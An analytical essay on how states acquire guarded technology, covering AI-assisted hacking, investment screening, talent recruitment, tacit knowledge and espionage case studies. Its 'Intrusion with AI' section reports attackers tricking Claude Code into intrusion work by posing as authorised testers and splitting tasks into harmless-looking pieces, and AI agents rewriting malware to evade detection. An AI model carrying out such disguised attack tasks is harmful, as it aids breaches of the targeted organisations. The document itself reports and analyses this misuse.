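Intruders who get into a company's network may still fail to steal its most guarded secret. It may be on a separate system that few accounts can reach, as the F-35's most sensitive data reportedly was. Intruders may also be caught before they reach the secret, copy only part of it, or fail to recognise it. Investigators found data theft in 40% of the incidents in Mandiant's report, according to longform.social, and the stolen data may not have been very valuable.

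Suppose intruders get into 20% of the companies they target, take data from 40% of those, and get the most guarded secret in a quarter of these thefts. Their chance of getting it from any one target is 0.2 × 0.4 × 0.25, or 2%. A newspaper that counted every break-in as a success would report a rate ten times as high. But a state that made 20 independent attempts on the same secret would still have a 33% chance of getting it (1 − 0.98²⁰).

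The Microsoft case is a reason not to take too much comfort from the 2%. A signing key is a very small file, and Microsoft found no record of its key being taken. When a company can prove that intruders got in but not that they took its main secret, the theft may have failed, or the evidence may have been lost.

### Intrusion with AI

In mid-September 2025 the AI company Anthropic detected a Chinese state-sponsored group using Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, to break into other organisations. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) says the group targeted roughly 30 entities, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions but gave no exact number. If a handful means three to six, the group got into about 10 to 20% of its targets.

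The operators chose the targets and split the work into tasks that each looked harmless. They told Claude that they worked for security firms carrying out authorised tests. Claude then searched for weaknesses, tried stolen credentials and sorted the stolen data by its intelligence value. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. The operators intervened mainly to approve the next stage, such as moving from looking for a flaw to exploiting it, or to decide which data to take.

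The model's errors also hindered the operators. Its output included credentials that did not work and public information presented as important discoveries, so people had to check the results. Anthropic considered this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. The group used mostly ordinary, freely available hacking tools, which suggests that AI saved the group labour more than it provided new methods.

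By the autumn of 2026 several states' hackers were working this way. The Hacker News' *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using Autonomous AI to Attack Government* (2026) describes two Chinese operations that used the same open-source AI tool, made for security testing. In one, the group Vapor Panda targeted more than 200 organisations, including foreign ministries, and planted malware at nine. In the other, a group aligned with the Chinese state took part in a supply-chain compromise of ConnectWise, a company that makes software for managing other firms' computers. The group's AI agents tried to sign in to more than 2,250 organisations' cloud systems. In several attacks, the group gained privileged access less than three hours after first targeting an organisation.

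Vapor Panda planted malware at fewer than 5% of its targets, while the Claude Code campaign breached perhaps 10 to 20% of its targets. Planting malware and breaching a target are different measures, so these figures aren't evidence that AI attacks are getting worse. Both cases do show that an automated campaign can fail against most of its targets and still get into some.

AI has also helped a state-linked group to steal guarded technology. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a Russian espionage group that targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly connected with Ukraine, diplomacy or defence. The group stole a complete software development kit for a drone's vision system, then spent several days using it to work out how the system was built, who supplied the parts and what the company planned to release next. When security products recognised the group's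 malware, its AI agents rewrote the malware until the products no longer detected it. This makes detection a weaker defence, because getting around it used to take attackers weeks of work.

These reports come disproportionately from companies that monitor how customers use their models. In an opinion article, Lee argues that hackers who use Chinese models are harder to detect because their developers don't report abuse. Lee cites a finding by the Taiwanese security firm TeamT5 that Chinese state-affiliated groups more than doubled their attacks after they began using DeepSeek and other open models. In July 2026, an AI-run intrusion into Taiwanese government systems compromised at least 85 accounts and took more than 2,500 personnel records. Investigators could not tell which model was used.

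The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency thinks the new tools have changed the speed and number of attacks but not the techniques, according to The Hacker News. AI has therefore raised n, the number of attempts, more clearly than p, the chance that each one succeeds. But automated attacks also leave more traces, according to *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026). That could raise c, the chance that a failure leads the owner to close every route.

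Suppose each attempt has a 2% chance of success and c is 5%. The attacker then has about a 15% chance of succeeding within ten attempts and a 29% chance within a hundred. If the hundred attempts are so noisy that c rises to 20%, the chance falls to 9%, which is lower than with ten quiet attempts. These figures assume that the owner closes every route, but Storm-0558 almost immediately tried other ways into the same mailboxes after Microsoft cancelled the stolen key. A patient state can also use AI for the preparation and leave the last steps to people.

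### Software flaws found by AI

According to Otto, Google counted 22 zero-days that attackers exploited in August 2026, up from 11 per month earlier in the year and an average of eight per month in 2025. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) found that AI is measurably changing how fast people discover and exploit flaws. The August count fits that finding, but it covers only one month, and part of the increase could come from investigators getting better at spotting zero-days.

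Other evidence shows more directly that attackers automate the work. In November Google described a system run by Russian-speaking hackers that studied newly published fixes, wrote attacks on the flaws those fixes revealed and carried them out with no person involved. Google did not tie it to a state, and the known targets were French websites in media, entertainment and education. Less than two months earlier, Anthropic had reported that Chinese undergraduates were running an operation to produce attack code. CyberScoop notes that this was one of several signs that state hackers are losing their advantage in skill. States still have more money and patience, and can now buy or copy what the students produce.

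Defenders use these abilities too. Anthropic's investigators used Claude extensively to analyse the data from the Claude Code campaign, and Anthropic argues that the skills that make a model useful to attackers also make it crucial for defence. Anthropic has an interest in that argument because it sells the model. Attackers' use of AI also has limits. After vendors fixed two flaws in PHP, a programming language widely used for websites, on 21 October 2026, hundreds of supposed attack programs appeared within days. According to Otto, most did not work and were probably AI-generated.

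Whether AI helps defenders more than attackers depends partly on whether both sides find the same flaws. Suppose a program has 100 serious flaws and its maker uses AI to find and fix 90. If an attacker's tools have an independent 20% chance of finding each of the remaining ten, the attacker has an 89% chance of finding at least one. But if both sides use similar models, the attacker's tools will tend to miss the same ten flaws. If the chance of finding each is only 2%, the attacker's overall chance drops to 18%. A state with a much better model than the defender's, or with experts who look for flaws the models miss, would have a chance closer to 89%. Fixes also protect only the companies that install them, and each published fix can show attackers where to find a flaw that slower companies still have.

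## Company purchases, joint ventures and hiring

A state can acquire a guarded technology without stealing it by buying the company that owns it, taking a minority stake in that company, demanding a joint venture as a condition of market access, or hiring people who know how the technology works. All of these can be legal, and the owner often agrees to the transfer.

### Where each route becomes illegal

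Buying a company gives the buyer its patents, documents and equipment, and usually most of its staff, along with their tacit knowledge. In the United States, a committee of government agencies called CFIUS examines foreign purchases for risks to national security. Most filings are voluntary, but the law requires them for some deals, including certain investments in companies with "critical technologies", a category that follows American export-control lists.

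Minority shareholders normally get financial information and a vote. Some also negotiate a board seat or access to technical information, and CFIUS can review even a small stake in a sensitive company if it brings such rights. An investor acts improperly if it passes on secrets it agreed to keep or breaks conditions the government set for the deal.

When a joint venture obliges a foreign company to share its technology, the transfer is not theft, because the company consents, however reluctantly. The company may still break export law if it sends controlled technical data without a licence. China's foreign investment law, in force since 2020, forbids officials to force technology transfer by administrative means, but a company that needs a permit may offer its technology without a written demand.

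Hiring is lawful until the recruit brings the old employer's files or breaks a duty of secrecy.

### Technology in exchange for market access

Holmes, McGrattan and Prescott (2015), in *Quid Pro Quo*, write that exchanging technology for market access was common in developing countries by the 1970s, and that China kept the policy after many others had relaxed it. In *The Costs of Quid Pro Quo*, they add that big multinationals typically agree to the exchange because the Chinese market is so large.

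In an early example, China demanded technology from the aircraft maker McDonnell and the right to make ever larger parts of the airliners it bought, according to the journalist John Fialka, whom ITIF cites. As Chinese factories learned to build nose cones and fuselages, Chinese fighters began to appear with better fuselages and aluminium skins. Volkswagen's joint ventures with SAIC and FAW also required technology transfer, which improved China's knowledge of carmaking, according to DW. In both cases the local partner gained tacit knowledge by doing the work.

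Holmes and colleagues estimated the overall effect with an economic model of several countries. Foreign companies in the model give up part of their "technology capital" (know-how a company can use in more than one place) in return for access to China. The model fit the data much better with this exchange than without it. In the model, China gained a great deal and the countries that invested there lost. The result supports the view that the transfers were large, but it depends on the model's assumptions and does not include a count of guarded technologies.

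Firm-level data have a similar limit. ITIF (2024) summarises a working paper by Xiao Ma and Yiran Zhang on the spread of know-how from more than 270,000 multinational firms in China between 2000 and 2015. Ma and Zhang counted any firm with a foreign investor as multinational, so most of these firms probably had no closely guarded technology to give up. Neither study gives a success rate, which would require a count of the companies that refused.

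### Talent programmes

Governments recruited foreign experts long before China's modern programmes. Kao and Tadepalli note that the American chemical industry caught up in the 19th century by hiring German chemists who brought trade secrets with them, and that the United States recruited hundreds of German scientists after the Second World War through Operation Paperclip.

China launched Project 111 in 2006 to recruit 1,000 experts from the world's top 100 universities and research institutes, and the Thousand Talents Program followed in 2008. After American investigators began scrutinizing the Thousand Talents Program, China took its list of members offline and launched the National High-end Foreign Experts Recruitment Plan. The new plan seeks people in senior positions at "internationally renowned companies and institutions", according to a guide quoted by ITIF.

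Some applications to talent programs led directly to crime. Yu Long, who worked at an American aerospace research centre, applied to the Thousand Talents Program in 2013, and Chinese recruiters asked for documents to support the application's claims. Federal agents arrested Long in 2014 after Long tried to fly to China with papers on the engines of the F-22 and F-35 fighters. Asking candidates to prove their experience is normal, but it can become a request for secrets if all of that experience is confidential.

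An FBI web page quoted by Kao and Tadepalli says that talent plans "usually involve undisclosed and illegal transfers". The publicly known cases are far too few to show this. Suppose 20 of the 164 cases in their dataset involved the Thousand Talents Program, which is probably an overestimate. If "usually" were true of the programme's 7,000 participants, more than 3,500 of them would have made illegal transfers, or about 175 for every known case. The programme's main effect was more likely the lawful movement of skilled people.

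### How many deals governments stop

Purchases leave better records than hiring because governments screen them.

| | United States, 2025 | EU members, 2024 | United Kingdom, year to March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filings or deals reviewed | 347 | 3,136 | 1,324 |
| Allowed with conditions | 15 | 9% of decided cases | 8 |
| Blocked by order | 2 | 1% of decided cases | 1 |

The EU total comes from Dechert's *2026 FDI and National Security Review*, which warns that Sweden's new screening system inflated it with many harmless deals. A&O Shearman reports that EU members cleared 86% of decided cases without conditions and buyers withdrew another 4%. In Britain, 98.9% of deals went ahead without intervention, according to Goodwin's *UK National Security and Investment Regime* (2026). Dechert's *Insights from the Latest UK National Security and Investment Act Report* (2026) notes that the number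 of final orders, which block a deal or set conditions for it, fell from 17 to nine.

Counting only formal bans understates the effect of screening. In the United States, buyers abandoned seven more deals in 2025 because CFIUS either found no acceptable safeguards or proposed terms that the parties refused. CFIUS received 207 full notices that year, but 37 were refilings of deals that the parties had withdrawn, which leaves about 170 separate deals. Screening stopped nine of them, including the formal bans, or roughly 5%. These numbers exclude buyers who never made an offer because they expected a refusal.

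Chinese investors filed 33 notices, more than investors from any other country, but many were repeat filings. When CFIUS counts each deal once, Japan, the United Arab Emirates and Canada lead. Only eight of the 166 filings that involved critical technology companies had a Chinese buyer, while 20 had a Japanese buyer. Chinese buyers may have lost interest in such companies or given up hope of approval.

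Some deals also escape review. In 2025, CFIUS identified thousands of possible unfiled deals, looked into 90 and asked for a filing in nine. It enforces the conditions it sets on deals only lightly. At the end of the year, it was monitoring 234 agreements and sets of conditions, and its member agencies had made 40 site visits that year. At that rate, a company could expect a visit about once every six years, though CFIUS also uses outside auditors and regular reports.

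### Kuka, Aixtron and Lattice

In 2016 Midea, a Chinese maker of air conditioners and microwaves, bought the German robot maker Kuka. German newspapers complained of a sell-out. Johannes Fottner, a professor in Munich, says that no German investor made a suitable bid (quoted in Kaulfuhs-Berger, *Germany and China*, 2025). Kuka sold its US aerospace business to satisfy American regulators (Fortune, 2016).

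Midea got the rest of the company. The evidence that the sale transformed Chinese robotics is weak, although DW says it appears to have proved the critics right. *Is China Leading the Robotics Revolution?* (Grant-Chapman, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that China imported nearly three-quarters of its robots a decade ago and now makes 57% of them at home. It attributes this shift to state support, cheap local parts and huge demand from Chinese factories, and names Estun and Siasun, which have made factory robots for decades, as the leading Chinese producers. In China's car industry, domestic manufacturers still supplied only 31% of robots eight years after the sale.

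Kuka's revenue rose from €3.5 billion in 2017 to €4.1 billion in 2023, but the company has since announced 560 job cuts. heise's *German robotics company Kuka now plans to cut a total of 560* attributes the cuts to weak demand, especially from carmakers, and also mentions growing competition from Asia.

Aixtron, another German company, makes machines that deposit very thin layers of material for chips. A Chinese fund, Fujian Grand Chip, agreed to buy it for €670 million. The fund's ultimate owners included investors with Chinese government ownership, according to Semiconductor Today's *Obama bars Fujian Grand Chip's takeover of Aixtron's US business* (2016). Compound Semiconductor's *President Obama blocks Aixtron takeover* explains that the worry was about gallium nitride, a material used in LEDs and military radar. Germany cleared the deal and then withdrew its clearance. On 2 December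 2016, Barack Obama prohibited the purchase of Aixtron's American business, and the whole bid ended within a week.

Fujian Grand Chip failed to buy Aixtron, but by the end of the decade another Chinese company, AMEC of Shanghai, was a leading supplier of the same kind of machine to LED makers. AMEC's founder, Gerald Yin, had worked for American chip-equipment companies before returning to China in 2004. There is no public evidence that AMEC used Aixtron's secrets, and it had begun work on these machines before the bid failed.

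In September 2017 Donald Trump blocked Canyon Bridge, a fund with Chinese state money, from buying Lattice, an Oregon company whose chips customers can reprogram. The fund did not get Lattice's technology, but less than two weeks later it agreed to buy Imagination Technologies, a British designer of graphics processors. That deal went through in Britain, where screening of foreign purchases was weaker.

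### Whether screening stops a state or diverts it

These three cases suggest that screening can stop a state from acquiring a particular company, but often not from gaining the general capability. The comparison is skewed, because governments block deals when they think the technology is hard to replace. Kuka had strong Japanese and European competitors, which made a ban less useful.

Screening purchases helps less if states switch to other routes, but it still helps. Suppose a state has a 50% chance of getting a technology by purchase and an independent 30% chance of getting it by hiring or theft. Its overall chance is 65% (1 − 0.5 × 0.7), and banning the purchase would reduce that to 30%. If the state then puts more effort into hiring and theft and raises their combined chance to 45%, the ban lowers the risk by 20 percentage points instead of 35.

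Hiring a few of a company's staff is also likely to work less well than buying the company. A purchase delivers a team that can keep improving the product, whereas a few recruits may lack the equipment and colleagues they relied on. Screening purchases therefore causes the longest delay when a technology depends on a whole organisation, and may cause very little when a handful of engineers can rebuild it.

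Buyers can also look for countries with weaker screening. The EU is trying to narrow these gaps with a new screening regulation, which entered into force on 16 July 2026 with an 18-month transition, according to Romania Insider's *The European Union strengthens FDI screening*. Governments still have to decide what counts as a foreign buyer. When the Munich robotics start-up Franka Emika became insolvent in 2023, it was bought by Agile Robots, which is Chinese-run but also based in Munich. A rival bidder asked the German government to intervene, but the sale went through.

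### Stakes in AI companies

It is hard to tell how often governments review foreign investment in AI developers. American law requires CFIUS to keep even the existence of a filing confidential in most cases, and its statistics use industry codes that group AI developers with other software and research companies. Goodwin reports that Britain plans to narrow its mandatory filing rules for AI and widen them for data centres.

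Some state-backed funds have openly made large investments in AI companies. MGX, a fund backed by Abu Dhabi, was one of the first funders of Stargate, OpenAI's data-centre venture, in January 2025. Qatar's sovereign wealth fund joined Anthropic's funding round in September 2025. Neither investment is evidence of an attempt to get model weights.

Buying a stake in an AI company rarely gives an investor the model weights, because shareholders have no personal right to the company's files. Even a director who sees budgets and product plans ordinarily has no reason to receive a copy of a model. Giving one investor the weights would also hurt the other shareholders, since anyone who has them can run the model without paying. If a deal offers technical access, CFIUS can require the company to withhold trade secrets, separate its computer networks and restrict communication with the investor.

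An investor's access to model weights depends more on its commercial contracts than on the size of its stake. Microsoft has rights to use OpenAI's models because it negotiated them, and a passive investor with an equally large stake would not have those rights. An investor that also runs the data centre hosting a model may have physical access to the machines that hold the weights. Buying the whole developer would transfer the weights, so a government that wants to protect them has good reason to screen full takeovers even if it is relaxed about small stakes.

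In December 2025, Meta announced that it was buying Manus, a Singapore-based company with Chinese founders that makes AI agents. China opened a review in January 2026 and in April ordered the parties to undo the deal, which is the best-known reversal of an AI purchase. Manus had built its product largely on other companies' models, so Meta was mainly buying software and a team. People would still know what they learned while the companies were together, even if such an order returned the shares.

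### Hiring AI researchers

Chinese companies have also hired from American AI developers. Wu Yonghui left Google DeepMind for ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, in early 2025. That December, Tencent named Yao Shunyu, a former OpenAI researcher, its chief AI scientist. These were ordinary job changes between private companies, and American companies recruit from one another in the same way. California, home to several leading developers, does not enforce most agreements that would stop an employee from joining a competitor.

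Hiring researchers is a good way to get algorithmic insights, because they can remember which training methods worked and which expensive experiments failed. Investment screening does not apply to job offers. Hiring is a poor way to get weights, because a frontier model may contain hundreds of billions of numbers or more, which no recruit can memorise.

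## Whether the thief can use what was taken

A state that steals a design without hiring the designers may be unable to build it. Its success depends on how much the technology relies on tacit knowledge and on what the state can already make.

### Tacit knowledge and absorptive capacity

People can store and copy explicit knowledge, such as a formula or a drawing, but not the tacit knowledge that comes with practice. MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* gives the example of riding a bicycle. Most people know how to ride one, but they teach children by showing them and letting them practise, because written instructions would hardly help.

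Whether a company or country can use stolen technology depends partly on its absorptive capacity, meaning the skills, tools and suppliers it already has and can apply to new knowledge. The economists Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal, who introduced the term around 1990, argued that companies build this capacity partly by doing their own research. The same file can therefore be very valuable to one thief and useless to another. Sinovel could use American Superconductor's source code within months because it already had the turbines that the code controlled.

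### Nuclear weapons design

In 1995 the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argued that the world could, in a sense, uninvent nuclear weapons. If nobody designed or built one for about two generations, the tacit knowledge might die out, and later designers would have to reinvent the weapons even if they had all the documents. A thief who has the documents but has never worked with the designers is in a similar position.

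The physicists who began the Manhattan Project expected the design to be easy once they had enough uranium or plutonium. MacKenzie and Spinardi, in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, recount that Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join Los Alamos for that reason. The laboratory eventually needed several thousand staff, many of them for engineering work that the physicists had underestimated. MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed nearly fifty current and former employees of American weapons laboratories. Designers insisted that their computer programs, some up to a million lines long, did not remove the need for human judgement. Only a few dozen people in the country were fully experienced designers.

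Britain's programme also supports the argument. British scientists had worked at Los Alamos, yet Britain took longer to copy the first American bomb than the original project had taken to build it. But the British and Soviet delays are weaker evidence than they seem, because both countries also had to build an industry to produce the plutonium.

Dennis describes a better case in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*. When the United States opened a second weapons laboratory at Livermore in 1952, its designers had access to everything Los Alamos had written down. Their first two tests failed, and one did not knock over the tower that held the device. The comparison is imperfect because the Livermore designers were deliberately trying new designs and materials. Dennis also cites news reports that China gave Pakistan a bomb design and enough enriched uranium for two weapons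 in 1982, apparently with little effect on how fast Pakistan built its own.

MacKenzie and Spinardi concede that later programmes have advantages because they know roughly how hard the task is, can draw on skills from civilian nuclear power and conventional weapons, and may settle for a crude bomb. Dennis concludes that a lack of tacit knowledge makes a programme slower and more expensive but probably won't stop it. Tacit knowledge can also become less necessary without any theft. Laboratories that used an early method of copying DNA depended on a technician with "golden hands", but they can now buy a machine that does the work.

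### Gilli and Gilli's argument about complexity

In *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*, Gilli and Gilli (2019) argue that advanced weapons have become too complex for a rival to copy quickly, even with stolen data. Copying used to work well. In 1905 most of Japan's warships were British-made, and by 1913 Japan had two battleships faster and heavier than their British counterparts. Germany likewise caught up quickly with Britain's *Dreadnought*. China, however, has struggled to match the American F-22 fighter, although Gilli and Gilli say it has used cyber espionage more extensively than any other country.

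A combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s, tens of thousands in the 1950s and about 300,000 in the 2010s. The F-4 fighter of 1958 ran on 1,000 lines of software, and the F-35 of 2015 on 5.6 million. Each added part can conflict with those already there. 300 parts form about 45,000 possible pairs, and 300,000 parts form about 45 billion. Most pairs never interact, but the number of possible conflicts still grows much faster than the number of parts. A stolen drawing shows the arrangement that worked, but it may not show why the designers rejected the alternatives, which an engineer needs to know before changing anything.

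According to Gilli and Gilli, copying beats inventing only if the imitator can easily build the necessary industry and the inventor's know-how spreads easily. They think complexity has made both much less likely. They use stealth aircraft to show how little explicit knowledge can help an imitator. In 1962 a Soviet physicist published an explanation of how to reduce radar reflections, according to The Diplomat's *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (2019), and both Russia and China examined an American stealth aircraft lost over Serbia in the 1990s. The United States was still far ahead two decades later.

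Michael Horowitz and Shahryar Pasandideh replied in the same journal, in an exchange titled *Correspondence* (2019). Horowitz had earlier warned that military technology could become "increasingly lootable" as armies came to rely on commercial products. His warning seems right for some software but much less so for engines, so complexity protects some technologies more than others.

Gilli and Gilli also set a high standard by asking whether a copy performs as well as the best existing weapon. A somewhat worse fighter may be good enough for a war close to home. China's J-20 stealth fighter entered service in 2017, about 12 years after the F-22. The gap is evidence that theft didn't make China equal, but it doesn't show that theft was useless, because nobody knows how long the J-20 would have taken without stolen data.

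### China's military jet engines

China could study foreign jet engines long before it could build comparable ones. In the early 1980s it bought two CFM56 airliner engines, whose core design came from an American bomber engine. From 1992 it imported Russian fighters with modern engines. China began work on its own fighter engine, the WS-10, in the late 1980s. After serious quality problems, the WS-10 came into use in twin-engine fighters around 2010. China did not use it widely in the single-engine J-10, which has no backup if the engine fails, until about 2020.

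The WS-10 took roughly 20 years to enter service and 30 to become a standard engine for single-engine fighters. Pratt & Whitney needed about six years to bring the comparable American F100 into service in the 1970s, though the company started with decades of experience.

Chinese engineers had complete engines to take apart, so secrecy about the design explains little of this delay. But they could not see how the manufacturers had made the parts. Turbine blades work in gas hotter than the melting point of their metal, so manufacturers grow each blade as a single crystal with cooling channels inside. Cutting a blade open can reveal its shape and composition, but not the exact temperatures and timing of the casting, or how to avoid discarding most of each batch.

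Some of the knowledge needed to build a modern engine is written down and a thief could copy it, while the rest comes only with practice. We can't separate the two precisely. Gilli and Gilli note that a tenth of a millimetre can matter in such an engine, so even with complete stolen instructions, China would probably have needed years of trial production. The delay was also partly organisational, because China did not combine its main engine makers into one large state company until 2016.

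Airliner engines show that it can take many years to make use of stolen technology. American prosecutors allege that between 2010 and 2015 Chinese intelligence officers and hackers working for them stole data on a new airliner engine from companies including a French one whose Suzhou office they had infiltrated. A Chinese state-owned company was developing a similar engine at the time. In 2025, ten years after the last alleged intrusion, China was still testing its engine, and its C919 airliner still flew with engines from a foreign supplier. The stolen data may still have saved some work.

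### Lithography machines for advanced chips

A lithography machine uses light to project a circuit pattern onto a silicon wafer. The most advanced machines use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only the Dutch company ASML makes them commercially. A laser produces the light by hitting droplets of molten tin. Glass would absorb this light, so extremely smooth mirrors from the German company Zeiss direct it. ASML had a prototype in 2001, but the first commercial chips made with EUV machines did not appear until 2019. The Dutch government has not allowed ASML to sell an EUV machine to China.

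In December 2025 Reuters reported that a team in Shenzhen that included former ASML engineers had built a prototype early that year, using parts from older, second-hand ASML machines. The prototype produced EUV light but had not yet made a working chip. The government wanted chips by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. The main obstacle was that the team could not get mirrors as good as Zeiss's.

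If the 2030 estimate is right, China will be about 11 years behind ASML's customers. The 24-year gap between the two prototypes exaggerates the difficulty, because China had little reason to build its own machine for much of that time. Its largest chipmaker ordered one from ASML in 2018. China's prototype took about six years from 2019, when it became clear that the ASML machine would not arrive.

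Secrecy, difficulty and export controls all contributed to the delay. Secrecy probably mattered most for the light source, where the team made good progress with the help of people who had worked on the original. It explains less of the trouble with the mirrors, because someone with all of Zeiss's drawings would still have to polish and measure the surfaces to within a fraction of a nanometre. Export controls added further delay, because a company that could buy the mirrors would not need to know how to make them. A reasonable guess is that secrecy accounts for a few of the 11 years, and difficulty and export controls for most of them.

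The prototype also shows a limit of Gilli and Gilli's argument. Tacit knowledge spreads slowly through documents, but a state can hire the people who have it.

### What spying did for East German industry

*Industrial Espionage and Productivity* (Glitz and Meyersson, 2020) used the records of East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, to estimate how much the country gained on average from industrial espionage, which case histories cannot show. It measured the gain in total factor productivity, which is how much an industry produces from a given amount of labour and capital. It estimated that without the spying, the ratio of East German to West German productivity would have been 13.3% lower at the end of the Cold War. If East German productivity was 35% of the West German level, it would have been about 30% without it.

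In a 2017 working paper, Glitz and Meyersson tested whether East Germany's productivity gap with West Germany narrowed more in industries that had received more information from Stasi informants in the West. They allowed for the initial size of the gap and for research in both countries, measured by patent applications. Their data came from a Stasi database that survived the fall of the Berlin Wall by luck. It lists 189,725 pieces of scientific and technical information with dates and keywords, and they used the keywords to assign the information to 16 industries.

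An industry might have received more information because the government was already favouring it in other ways. To deal with this, Glitz and Meyersson looked only at information from informants who were already active at the start of the period, and separately at what happened when informants suddenly stopped reporting. Both gave somewhat larger effects. They also found that the stolen information did not affect the gap between West Germany and other developed economies, where it should have made no difference.

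Most of the benefit came from relatively few high-quality items. It was largest in industries already close to the West German level, as one would expect if absorptive capacity matters. But electronics also gained, even though East Germany was very far behind in it. The working paper puts the productivity gap in electronics at 416% in 1989 and estimates that it would have been 562% without spying.

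About two-thirds of the information that Glitz and Meyersson could assign to an industry concerned computers and electronics. In November 1986 the optics company Carl Zeiss Jena asked the Stasi for documents and samples of a one-megabit memory chip, and informants delivered technology and samples in 1988. The company presented a prototype that September, but East Germany never mass-produced the chip.

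Spying also tended to replace East Germany's own research. The historian Kristie Macrakis judged the Stasi's technology programme a failure, partly because secrecy conflicted with the openness that science needs. Zatlin's *Out of Sight* also questions the programme's economic value, using the case of Gerhardt Ronneberger, one of its most capable spies. Glitz and Meyersson call the programme a success, and their data are better evidence of the average effect because they cover far more than one spy's career. But a gain of this size still left East Germany far behind.

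The result may not apply to other countries. East Germany had a planned economy and was under a Western trade embargo, as BSE's *The benefits of industrial espionage* points out. A country that can also buy foreign machines and hire foreign engineers might gain more from the same documents, or need them less.

### What theft cost American companies

Kao and Tadepalli measured the victims' losses. They compared companies that spies had targeted with others in the same narrow industry, before and after the espionage began. Within five years, the revenue of companies that lost information was about 40% lower than it would otherwise have been. Their actual sales may have shrunk by less. If a company started with $1 billion in revenue and its competitors grew by half, a 40% shortfall would leave it with $900 million instead of $1.5 billion.

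They also compared American, Chinese and other countries' exports of the targeted products with exports of closely related products that no known spy had targeted.

| | After successful thefts | After failed attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Victims' revenue | About 40% lower within five years | No significant change |
| Victims' research spending | Similar fall, but slower and less certain | No significant change |
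| American exports in the sector | About 40% lower after ten years | No decline |
| Chinese exports in the sector | Fell, then recovered, with no net gain | Rose |

The failed attempts make it more likely that theft caused the losses in revenue. If spies chose companies that were about to decline, companies whose thief was caught should have declined too. Badly run companies might still be easier to steal from and more likely to lose sales. Kao and Tadepalli found no significant differences beforehand between companies where theft succeeded and those where it failed, though with only 38 failed attempts they could have missed some. For research spending, the difference between successful and failed attempts was not statistically significant.

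The losses were concentrated in cases where the victim claimed high damages, and were largest in industries that spend relatively little on research. Kao and Tadepalli suggest that stolen technology stays valuable longer in industries that change slowly. The link between losses and damages claimed is less informative, because a company that has already lost a lot of revenue is likely to claim more.

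The export figures are much less certain. Kao and Tadepalli's December 2025 draft estimated that American exports fell by 60%, and the March 2026 version lowered that estimate to 40%. Such a large revision suggests the estimate depends heavily on the method.

Chinese exports did not rise on net, which is evidence against the idea that China typically steals a technology and then takes over the victim's foreign customers. This does not show that the thieves failed to use what they took. As Kao and Tadepalli acknowledge, export statistics miss the sales a Chinese factory gains at home when its products replace imports. Export statistics would also miss most of the benefit of a technology used in China's own weapons.

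The comparison is also least reliable for China. Chinese exports rose in sectors where attempted thefts had failed, although a failed theft should not help anyone. Kao and Tadepalli use that rise to estimate how Chinese exports would have grown without theft, which would mean that successful thefts held exports back. That is possible if stolen technology replaced better research at home, as it sometimes did in East Germany. But only 26 of the attempts linked to China failed, and a third of the product categories involved in those failures also appear among the successful thefts. The two groups of sectors may simply have been growing at different rates.

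The victims' lost revenue is better evidence about use than the export figures are. If nobody could use the stolen information, the victims should have done about as well as other companies. Their sales to China fell, which fits with Chinese customers finding another supplier, although their sales in the United States fell too. The victims did not withdraw from China or other foreign markets after discovering the theft, so withdrawal does not explain the losses. On average, somebody probably did use the information, even if the gains are hard to find in trade data.

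## Defences that held and defences that failed

In 1988 Stasi informants delivered samples of a one-megabit memory chip that East Germany never managed to mass-produce. The chip's owner failed to guard it but lost little. A defence can therefore hold in several ways. The state may never reach the secret, or someone may catch the thief before delivery. The state may also get the secret too late for it to matter much, or be unable to use it.

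| How the defence held | Example | What would show that it had not held |
|---|---|---|
| The state never reached the secret | Germany did not learn that Britain was reading its Enigma messages | An informant or copy that nobody knew about |
| Someone caught the thief before delivery | Federal authorities arrested David Yen Lee the day before his flight to Shanghai | An earlier delivery |
| The secret arrived too late to matter much | Soviet codebreakers probably read many US Navy messages months after the Navy sent them | Information that stayed valuable for years |
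| The state could not use the secret | Libya bought centrifuges but never enriched uranium | Later success by the thief, or by someone the thief supplied |

Defences deserve credit when they keep a secret out of reach or catch a thief. When a state gets a secret but can't use it, the reason is usually that the technology is difficult or the state lacks the skills, and these obstacles would not stop a more capable thief.

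### Why no known theft is weak evidence

From at least 1967, John Walker, a US Navy communications specialist, sold the Soviet Union the material it needed to read the Navy's encrypted messages. He retired in 1976, but his friend Jerry Whitworth kept supplying him until 1984. Smith (1997) reports in *Ultra and the Walker Case* that a KGB defector said the material had let the Soviets decrypt more than a million messages.

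Walker's ex-wife, not the Navy, exposed him by telephoning the FBI's Boston office in November 1984, according to FBI Studies (2015), which puts the KGB's payments to him at about $1 million. USNI News' *The Navy's Biggest Betrayal* (2014) recounts that Walker thought the spying might have continued without her. The FBI arrested him in May 1985.

Soviet ships had repeatedly turned up at the right place and time to watch American exercises. Rich Haver, a senior naval intelligence analyst, saw from the early 1970s that the Soviets knew things they should not have, but he had no proof. Investigators usually blamed careless conversations or patterns in the Navy's supply arrangements that a Soviet analyst could have pieced together.

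Smith suggests several reasons why nobody seriously questioned the ciphers. The National Security Agency (NSA), which was responsible for them, may have been reluctant to believe its own systems had failed. Replacing the ciphers worldwide would have been enormously expensive, and Walker and Whitworth could have sold the replacements too. The Soviets probably also used the information sparingly to protect their source.

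An owner who knows of no theft should therefore be only slightly reassured. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a state has stolen a secret, and that a theft has a 30% chance of coming to light within ten years. If ten years pass with no sign of theft, the chance that the state has the secret falls only to 41%. If a theft had a 90% chance of coming to light, it would fall to 9%. The reassurance depends on how good the owner is at discovering thefts, and the Navy was much worse at this than it believed.

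Defectors have exposed other spies years after the spying ended. NCISA History (2019) describes an American named Rhodes who gave the Soviets information about code work and embassy staff. He broke off contact in 1953, and the United States learned of his spying in 1957 only because a Soviet spy defected.

### The secret that Britain could read Enigma

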